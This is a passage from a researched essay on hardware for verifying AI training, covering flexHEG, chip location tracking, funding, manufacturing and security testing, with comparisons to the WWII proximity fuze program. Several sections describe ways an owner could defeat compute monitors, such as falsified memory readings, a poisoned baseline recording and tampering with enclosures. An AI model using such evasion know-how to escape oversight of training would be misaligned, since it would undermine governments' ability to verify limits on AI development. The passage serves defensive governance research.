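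That condition is one of the unsolved problems, because an attacker might falsify what the processor reads from memory. The volume of data is another. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the record, so a million chips would add 10 gigabytes a second, more than a storage drive can write. The guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves in a way that depends on the rule. It is also unclear how reliably they could recognise a particular kind of training from the record.

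### The development roadmap

Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects for an outside research team with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates of the labour are:

| Project | Main result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | Existing tamper-evident methods adapted to data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A study of existing network cards, then an open-source processor design | 12–44 |
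| Compute graph | A language for describing the work, ways to check it and translation tools | About 24 |
| Automatic checks | Software that decides whether the work followed the rules | 4 for basic rules, at least 10 more for advanced ones |

With only basic rules, the total is 42 to 82 person-years, not counting combining the four results. Each project depends on the ones before it, so forty people would need longer than the one to two years it would take if the work could be divided evenly. Petrie and Aarne recommend overlapping some of the work, as is typical of a crash program. For example, the team writing the automatic checks could start with an existing compute-graph format before the final one was ready. The roadmap also suggests exploring alternative designs in parallel if there are enough researchers.

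Petrie and Aarne think the finished system could be deployed within two to four years, through a firmware update or added parts, if it is easy to fit to existing chips. If not, chip makers would have to build it into new products. Adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers begin serious work. If they began in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

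Both parts of the longer estimate are uncertain. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, so the figure of one to four years is a rough guess. The estimate of how long older chips will take to become obsolete comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, and assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, the older chips will take longer to become obsolete.

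Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They wrote in April 2025 and estimated two to four years, so even if work had started immediately, it would have met that date only if it finished near the short end of that range. They expect that help from chip designers could speed up the work dramatically, but don't estimate by how much. More money and engineers could shorten the design work, but would do less to reduce the wait for older chips to become obsolete.

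In 2026, the verification system as a whole was about as far along as the shell fuze was in late 1940. Some of its parts were already sold for other purposes, a prototype had tested one way of taking measurements, and the complete device was still only a plan.

### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Location checking has advanced furthest, mainly because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays and server data to assess whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no date for the requirement.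 The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

Fleet Intelligence is in use in much larger numbers than the proximity fuze was in September 1942, when Crosley was only starting full production. But by then a ship's crew had fired the fuze at aircraft that were trying to evade it. The number of chips in use does not show how well Fleet Intelligence would work against an owner who wanted to deceive it. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

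Congress may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes that version as requiring advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

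Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, however, said Nvidia had told him that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him as saying that the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Still, the tool Nvidia now plans to require overseas makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

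On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the bill needed to join the package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill had not yet become law, and it would not necessarily require pings. The Commerce Department could require location tracking or inventory monitoring, and the draft also allowed inspections and company statements. The bill would apply only to chips shipped abroad and would not require reports on what they compute, so it would provide only part of what an agreement between governments would need.

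### Objections from chip makers and the replies

Nvidia's slogan against such measures is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the worry is that spies or criminals could use any access that a chip maker built for a government. Supporters of the bill reply in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or another mechanism that hinders the chip's operation. That is a reasonable answer for pings, since a chip can confirm its identity without giving anyone control over it.

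That answer is weaker for flexHEG, because some versions are meant to stop a chip from working. For example, a chip might need a new licence every few months, or destroy itself if someone opened the enclosure. To address this, the designers propose dividing control among several parties, publishing the design, and guaranteeing owners a fallback mode with a minimum level of performance that no later update could remove. But if the fallback mode had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation. Parties that wanted only verification could leave out the means of disabling the chip.

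*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer) also objects that tracking would introduce new security flaws and impose large costs on trusted American companies. It favors better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) answers the security objection by arguing that commercial chips already suffer from rushed testing and that a patient, open review could produce safer ones. This is probably right, but a crash program would create pressure to rush that review.

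The chip makers could also lose sales if foreign customers stopped trusting American hardware. The flexHEG designers suggest that a 1% to 2% increase in cost might be acceptable in ordinary use, or 5% if regulations required it. To reassure governments that suspect the device of spying on them, Aarne and Petrie propose using two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs of countries. The chip would stop if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, with fewer ways to prove that a design is sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

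## Design teams, money and government orders for AI chip verification

In 1940 the NDRC could choose a university or company with a suitable laboratory, pay its costs and pass the result to armed services that wanted it. Today there are engineers who could design verification features and contracts for paying them. The main thing missing is a customer that wants the finished product and buys enough chips to influence their design.

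### Companies that can design a leading AI chip

Roughly ten organisations can design a leading AI accelerator. The American ones include Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with other companies. Amazon has a design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, which TIME visited in Texas for *Inside Amazon's Race to Build the AI Industry's Biggest Datacenters*. China has Huawei and several smaller firms. Perhaps only three or four companies have designed chips that were used to train the most advanced models.

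Ten is twice the number of companies whose tubes Section T tested, but the Navy needed only one of those companies to succeed. An agreement to limit AI training would need a verification feature in nearly every leading chip, because a developer could otherwise use the chips that lacked it. If five chip designers each had an independent 80% chance of adding the feature by a deadline, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, but the chance that all five did would be only 0.8^5, or 33%.

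Parallel development could still help with the feature itself, since several teams could try different designs and every chip maker could then adopt the best one. But while Sylvania had good reason to want its tubes to work, some chip makers, such as Google and Amazon, have mixed motives because they also run data centres that an agreement would restrict.

### Teams working on verification hardware

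The field is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 meeting on verification. The Applied Physics Laboratory had about 100 staff in 1942, but they worked on the fuze full time, while many of the people at the workshop probably had other jobs.

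Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the rack's cables, and a separate computer can then repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also lists work on power measurements and on wiping chips' memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods and developing open standards for them.

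A single researcher can also make progress. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and measures the current without interrupting it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training a model or running one. A program learned only from recordings of the permitted work, which was idling and running a model, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

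The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, but a single alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate. A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and someone would have to test the method on many chips whose owners wanted to defeat it.

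### What an outside team can change

Only some verification work requires help from the chip's designer. The table draws mainly on the options that Petrie and Aarne compare.

| Change | Who could make it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensors and network taps | An outside team with access to the data centre | They measure the chip's activity only indirectly or see only what leaves the server |
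| New network card | An outside team, or a cloud company that designs its own | It misses traffic on the faster links inside a server |
| Secure enclosure | An outside team | It has to fit existing servers and their cooling |
| Device in a spare slot that reads the chip's memory | An outside team, if the chip's designer allows the access | An attacker might falsify the readings |
| New firmware | The chip's designer | Outsiders would find it hard to check on a secret design |
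| New circuits in the chip | The chip's designer | They take years and cannot go into chips already sold |

The chip's designer should handle the firmware because many chips run only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, so an outside team could write a suitable program but be unable to install it. Even the device in a spare slot depends on the designer. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its chips' memory, but its Confidential Computing mode blocked such access in April 2025.

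Outsiders could build an early verification system around the chip. One network card or enclosure might suit chips from several companies, so the program would depend less on every chip designer succeeding. However, someone would have to attach the equipment after the chips left the factory, and a smuggler or a government could divert some of them first.

Section T also began with parts it could buy immediately, but it soon needed tube makers to change their tubes. A verification team would probably need similar help from chip designers.

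### Research contracts and the sums involved

The OSRD paid contractors' costs whether or not they solved the problem, and often let them start before signing a contract. The US government still has flexible ways to pay for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, typically pays several teams for a few years under one manager, who can drop the weaker teams. An "other transaction" agreement lets an agency negotiate terms, including rights to inventions, outside the ordinary purchasing rules. The agency can also order production of a successful prototype without holding a new competition. The Army used such an agreement in July 2020 to order 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for $1.95 billion, months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

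The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year program of about $30 million for verification hardware. It suggests either a DARPA-style program or a focused research organisation, usually a non-profit that works on one technical problem for a fixed time. The DARPA-style program could pay competing teams to try different ideas, while the research organisation would have one closely integrated team, which might work faster. IFP advises against scattered academic grants because it expects them to produce slow work with little relevance to the latest chips.

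The program would end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would then take over. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per engineer per year, $30 million would pay for 120 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a system with basic rules would take 42 to 82 person-years, so the money would cover one attempt at the high estimate or nearly three at the low one, before any spending on equipment. Five parallel teams, each building a whole system, would need a larger budget.

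Section T cost $26.4 million, or about $500 million in today's money, since consumer prices have risen about nineteenfold since 1943. That is about 17 times what IFP proposes, though the unadjusted figures are similar. The difference is partly because Section T kept testing and redesigning fuzes long after production began, while IFP would leave that stage to companies.

Chip makers spend far more on their own research. Nvidia reported spending $12.9 billion on research and development in its financial year ending in January 2025, and its spending has grown since. The $12.9 billion works out to about $35 million a day, more than the $30 million IFP proposes for its entire three-year program. No government has committed that money.

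The US government could easily pay for the program, and so could Nvidia if its customers wanted the result, so a shortage of money is an unconvincing explanation for slow progress. Engineers' time may be harder to get, since a chip maker that assigns its best designers to verification has to take them off its next product. AI may free some of that time. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already using AI agents in its chip engineering by July 2026.

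Companies might also hesitate to share their designs with a public program. The OSRD had a similar problem with drug companies in its malaria research. According to Gross and Sampat, it let companies submit compounds in confidence if they had a commercial interest in them, and its final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. A verification program could protect chip makers' secrets in the same way, but IFP wants the verification hardware itself to be open to inspection, so the program would have to decide which parts of the chip outsiders need to see.

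### Why a small customer has little influence on design

The Navy bought every shell fuze, so if it wanted a different battery or safety switch, manufacturers had no other customer who might prefer the old one. Private companies buy most AI chips, in quantities large enough to shape what chip makers offer. Fortune (2025) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was used to partnerships that grew in stages, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who was ordering computing power by the gigawatt, wanted to go straight to a very large deal.

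Suppose a government buys 1% of a company's chips and asks for a verification feature in every chip the company sells. If the feature drives away 2% of the other customers, the company loses about twice the revenue it earns from the government. It could avoid this loss by making a special version for the government, but then the feature would be missing from chips in private data centres, which an agreement would need to cover. Compulsory priority orders could get the government its chips sooner without changing what other customers buy.

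The Navy used its money to influence design, but governments can also use regulation. A law could require the feature in every chip sold in a country, and export licences could require it in chips sold abroad. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that data-centre owners might accept a 20% increase in cost if leaders strongly supported the system, compared with 5% for an ordinary regulation. Regulation is slower than changing an order, as the Navy could do, because companies can lobby against a rule and legislators have to agree on it.

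Export licences give the United States little influence over China's own chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply. Bessent thought the companies were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese developers buy few American chips, adding a verification feature to those chips will reveal little about Chinese AI unless Huawei and other Chinese designers add it too.

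### Who would want a verification feature

Sailors wanted the fuze because it made them safer. A verification feature limits what a chip's owner can do or hide, so owners have a reason to prefer chips without one. But some owners would gain from being able to prove what they are doing.

IFP compares AI to the used-car market before cars had odometers. Buyers couldn't tell how far a car had been driven, so they hesitated to pay a good price even for a good car. Once sellers could prove the mileage, honest ones could charge more. Similarly, an AI developer might want to prove that a model had passed a safety test, and a cloud company might want to prove that nobody had tampered with a customer's work.

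Customers also have reason to want proof that they are getting the model they pay for, because a company relaying their questions could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which the provider commits to a particular model and proves that each answer came from it. The method needs no special chip, and Anthropic thinks it could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. IFP is more doubtful about relying on cryptography alone, because it considers that approach far too expensive for AI so far and easier to undermine without secure hardware.

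Verification could also help companies that would slow down if their rivals did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If companies can check each other, each can agree to slow down on the condition that the others do too, and none can gain an advantage by secretly breaking the agreement.

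The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July, "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by staff of several competing companies, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Its signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). These companies are among the largest users of AI chips, so their support is more useful than a similar request from outside the industry.

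Verification could begin before any new hardware exists. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research would need such an account, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

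Commercial demand falls short of what an agreement would require. A company that wants to reassure customers can switch verification on for those customers' work and leave the rest of its chips unmonitored. It also has little reason to pay for protection against attacks by its own government. Cankaya hopes, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, that ordinary buyers will pay for the first devices and give factories some practice. They might, but they probably wouldn't pay to monitor every chip or to make tampering difficult for a government. IFP likewise expects companies to build too little of this technology, and too late for the data centres planned over the next few years.

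### A design that rivals can inspect

Secrecy suited the wartime programs because the countries sharing the technology were allies. Britain could hand over a magnetron without requiring proof that the Americans would not use it against Britain. For AI chip verification, the US and China would each have to open their most valuable data centres to a device that the other side understood and perhaps helped to design.

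Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to reach a design that both sides could trust. The fastest is to examine and adapt an existing one. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, already publish much of what an inspector would need. But a design that looks sound can contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, so China would have good reason to worry that a chip design had been weakened too.

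A joint design would reduce that worry. Engineers from both sides would have to justify each choice, so a proposal with no clear technical purpose would attract suspicion. This would take longer than adapting an existing design, though Aarne and Petrie don't estimate by how much. Joint design might matter most for the physical enclosure, which is harder to prove sound than a processor's logic.

If the two blocs could not work together at all, each might supply its own parts. Aarne and Petrie suggest paired processors and nested enclosures. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make the enclosures as strong as possible. Swapping guarantee processors in the same way would be dangerous, because if a Chinese processor controlled an American chip's licence to operate, a hidden flaw might let China shut the chip down.

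Openness would also help with testing. The developers of the proximity fuze believed nobody could jam it, and because of secrecy they didn't learn otherwise until jamming specialists tried. If a verification device's design is public, independent specialists can look for such mistakes from the start. Attackers can too, so the device's security has to depend on secret keys and strong materials, not on a hidden design.

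### What the US–China talks of 2026 settled

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the agreements they have announced don't limit training or include a plan for inspecting chips. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

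The U.S. and China held the first dialogue in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as a useful step at a summit without major breakthroughs. China's account added that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The two countries planned another exchange for November.

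The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement creates little need for verification features, because a chip that counts training operations could not show whether a person had approved an attack. The leaders still disagreed in public about wider rules, to judge from Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

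Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She thought this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The incident channel could still help verification by giving officials who might one day negotiate a design a reason to keep meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

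### Whether an emergency would supply what is missing

In 1940, the threat of war took only weeks to end the long stalemate over government funding of outside research, which suggests that an emergency can remove obstacles quickly. The Covid pandemic similarly removed obstacles to vaccine development. Gross and Sampat describe how the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once, ran trials in parallel and paid for production capacity before anyone knew which would work. If a serious AI accident frightened governments, they could probably find $500 million for verification and order chip makers to cooperate.

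An emergency might also change what chip owners want. In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that verification tools are not ready, so a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Owners of idle chips would then have a strong reason to want a verification feature, perhaps as strong as the Navy's reason for wanting the fuze.

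Money did not solve every problem in the pandemic response. Gross and Sampat find that existing agencies such as the National Institutes of Health were slow to turn to new problems, and that political divisions may have made the research harder to organise. They suggest creating emergency funding arrangements in advance, or an agency that the government could activate in a crisis. Bush had the advantage of starting a new agency with few established procedures. Warp Speed could draw on years of earlier vaccine research, while verification has less finished work to build on.

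Fear could also make governments race harder. Axios quotes OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, who compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Economic pressure is also large, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to AI. Cankaya accepts that countries currently favour acceleration and that the means of verification alone would probably not change their minds.

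An emergency would give both governments a common reason to build a device they could both trust if they believed that AI itself was the danger. But it might end the talks if each thought the other was about to win a decisive military advantage. The Second World War is a poor guide here because the United States and Britain were allies against a common enemy, and they did not need Germany's approval for the fuze.

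An emergency seems likely to bring money and legal authority, and may bring demand, but it can't provide several years of earlier testing. This favours doing the inexpensive research beforehand, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Suppose a shutdown would cost data-centre owners $1 billion a day, and a $30 million program would let them reopen a month sooner. The program would save them $30 billion if the shutdown happened, so it would break even on average if the chance of a shutdown were one in a thousand.

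## Factories, testing and the installed stock of AI chips

If a government ordered a verification feature in 2026, it could use the factories that already make AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, close to the 22 million proximity fuzes that American industry made during World War II. If the feature fits inside an existing chip design, the same machines can make it along with the rest of the chip, without a new industry.

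### Output and bottlenecks in 2026

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,700 a day, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter. Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, more than double the figure a year earlier. Vera Rubin, a system that had only just gone on sale, brought in $20 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). By comparison, the Navy's fuze contracts for the whole war were worth about $19 billion in today's money.

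Five companies assembled the fuzes, with parts from more than 2,000 suppliers. Assembly of AI systems is also widely spread, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin, by Nvidia's count. The bottlenecks come earlier in production. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. TSMC also does most of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), which notes that the shares total 101%.

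Packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. TSMC has since expanded. Zeng (2026) gives its monthly targets as 165,000 wafers for its 3-nanometre process and 125,000 for CoWoS. But in June TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate that CoWoS supply was still about 20% short of demand. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026.

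A separate guarantee processor, the small chip that would check an accelerator's work, could avoid this queue because it would need neither CoWoS nor HBM. An older factory could probably make it. A modified accelerator would still have to wait for CoWoS and HBM.

With so few suppliers, a problem at one company can delay everyone. SK hynix had trouble with the data signals in its newest memory, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The fuze program also came to depend on one company, Sylvania, for its tubes, but Sylvania made them in 23 plants.

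The small number of suppliers is also an advantage for verification. If Nvidia and TSMC adopted a feature, most new AI computing power would have it, and inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. They would still need a separate arrangement for Huawei, which made about 6% of AI chips in 2025 through its own supply chain.

### How long a leading chip takes

Rubin, the processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, gives an idea of how long a new accelerator takes to develop. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, Nvidia said in January 2026 that development had begun three years earlier. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese report that the platform's six chips had taped out by 22 August 2025.

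| Date | Months since development began | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2023 | 0 | Development begins |
| By August 2025 | 31 | All six chips reportedly taped out |
| October 2025 | 33 | Planned start of trial production at TSMC |
| January 2026 | 36 | Nvidia announces "full production" |
| End of July 2026 | 42 | Nvidia has not yet recorded any Rubin sales |
| August to October 2026 | 43–45 | First sales, worth $20 billion |

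Wccftech said the January announcement came almost two quarters early, but "full production" evidently did not mean that customers had the product. Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in Nvidia's accounts up to July, and Kwon mentions a delay in the Rubin schedule.

The first fuzes came off a production line after 25 months, much less time than Rubin took to reach trial production, but output took another 27 months to reach 40,000 a day. Rubin went from trial production to $20 billion of sales in about a year. The chip industry takes longer to produce the first unit but increases output much faster, probably because its factories and customers already exist.

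Rubin was an ordinary commercial project, and a crash program might move faster. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it and Broadcom had taken only nine months to reach tape-out with Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, partly because OpenAI's models had helped with the design. Rubin took 12 to 14 months from tape-out to its first sales. If Jalapeño takes as long after tape-out, the total will be 21 to 23 months, slightly less than the fuze took to reach a production line. Petrie and Aarne's lower estimate of one year for adding a feature to chip designs therefore looks achievable for a single design, but less so for every leading design at once.

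Manufacturing is harder to speed up than design. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before shipment. A foundry can move urgent wafers to the front of the queue, but the wafers still have to go through every step. Designers can correct some late faults by changing only the chip's wiring layers, which avoids replacing all the masks.

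A fault found in a finished chip delays engineers by at least four months, whereas the fuze engineers could go from a failed test to a changed production line in two days. Chip designers therefore have to find most of their mistakes in simulation before tape-out.

### Add-on hardware in small batches

Add-on hardware is the best candidate for small early batches like the Rad Lab's hand-built radars. Modifying a leading accelerator for a trial makes little sense, because a set of masks costs about the same whether the foundry makes a hundred chips or a million. A team building an add-on could instead use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and change the design every few days.

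One of Nvidia's large racks holds 72 AI chips, so 72 devices would be enough for a realistic trial. O'Gara and colleagues write that developers typically train the most advanced models on more than 100,000 chips. Making a device for each of 100,000 chips would take 200 days at 500 a day, the rate of fuze assembly in October 1942. Fitting one to every AI chip shipped by late 2025 would take about as many devices as the entire fuze program produced.

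A feature built into the chip would be more secure than an add-on. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are much harder to alter if they never leave the chip. An add-on is also easier to detach, and smugglers could divert chips before anyone installs it.

Starting with add-ons in a few data centres would make sense while chip designers work on a permanent version. Even a few hundred devices would show how often they raise false alarms, overheat or interrupt the chips' normal work. Petrie and Aarne list all three among the problems a practical system must minimise.

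### Why a success rate is weak evidence

Test firings at Dahlgren gave results the same day, and the Navy was willing to start pilot production when 52% of the fuzes worked. Each working fuze was useful even if others failed, and bomber crews could not choose to face only the defective ones.

The owner of an AI chip has much more control. He can keep it for years and take spare copies apart to practise attacks until one works. He can then use that attack on every other chip with the same design.

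If failures were random, verification could manage with a far lower success rate than the fuze. Suppose a device detects tampering only 1% of the time, independently on each chip. An owner who tampers with 1,000 chips would escape detection with probability

0.99^1000 = 0.00004

or about one chance in 23,000. But if he finds a way to tamper that leaves no trace on this type of device, he can use it on all 1,000 chips and escape every time. A trial in which the device caught 99% of attempts would have been no protection, because he would use the method that worked.

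If a device has 20 possible weak points and its designers have a 95% chance of securing each one, they have only a 36% chance of securing all 20. They would also need to anticipate attacks that nobody has invented yet. The protection has to last as long as the chips remain useful for the most advanced AI, which may be nearly four years.

### Paying people to break it

The obvious way to look for such weaknesses is to hire skilled people to attack the device, and parallel teams are also useful here. If a device has a serious flaw and each of five independent teams has a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

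If all five fail, the device is probably safer than it seemed, but the result is not conclusive. Suppose there was an even chance of a serious flaw before the tests. The chance that one remains is then

0.5 × 0.7^5 / (0.5 × 0.7^5 + 0.5) = 0.14

Thirteen teams would have to fail to bring this below 1%. Even that calculation is optimistic, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and a government may have equipment that none of them can afford. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy specialists, still list protection against attackers with such resources as an open problem.

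The time, money and equipment an attack required are more informative than the percentage of attacks that failed. If a few people with ordinary laboratory equipment break the device in a week, a government certainly can. If a well-funded team fails after a year, the designers at least have a rough minimum for the resources an attack might require. Testing can start with the first enclosure, before the processor is ready, and should continue after installation because owners can keep trying to break the device.

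### What a formal proof can cover

Testing cannot cover every input to a circuit. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a billion computers, each testing a billion inputs a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A formal proof covers every possible input at once. Engineers describe the circuit mathematically, write down what it should do, and write a proof that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof.

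Chip makers have used formal proofs since the 1990s, especially to check arithmetic circuits, but proving a whole system correct has been slow. The 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years.

AI has made this kind of work much faster. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days and found mistakes in the published arguments, mostly small ones. If agents can handle a proof that long, labour should no longer be the main obstacle to proving a small guarantee processor correct.

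A computer can also check the proof. The United States and China could each use their own proof checker, so neither would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or the company that ran the AI. This matters because the two rivals would have to share the device.

But the mathematicians had already agreed on the theorem and had a human proof to follow. A new processor has no such proof, and its design may contain a fault that makes one impossible. Finding the fault before tape-out would still be valuable. Defining "secure" is a harder problem. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that extract secrets from processors through small differences in timing. The processors still gave correct answers, so proving that their answers were always correct would not have revealed the problem.

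A proof about the design also does not cover the physical device. An owner could still disturb the supply voltage, drill through the enclosure or feed the processor false readings. Axiom's result makes it plausible that a crash program could prove the processor's logic and firmware correct in months, but it does little to secure the enclosure, which may be the easier target for a government.

Inspectors would also have to check that the foundry had made the design the engineers had proved correct. The Navy's lot testing would work well here, because the foundry could not choose which chips the inspectors cut open. If the foundry had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95% of the time. Comparing tiny circuits with a drawing is slow, which is another reason to make the guarantee processor small and build it with an older manufacturing process.

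### The chips already installed

Even if every new chip had a verification feature, the older ones would remain in use. Call their total computing power S. If the world total grows by a factor g each year, it reaches S × g^t after t years, and the older chips still account for S of it. Ignoring retirements, the share with the feature is

1 − S / (S × g^t) = 1 − g^(−t)

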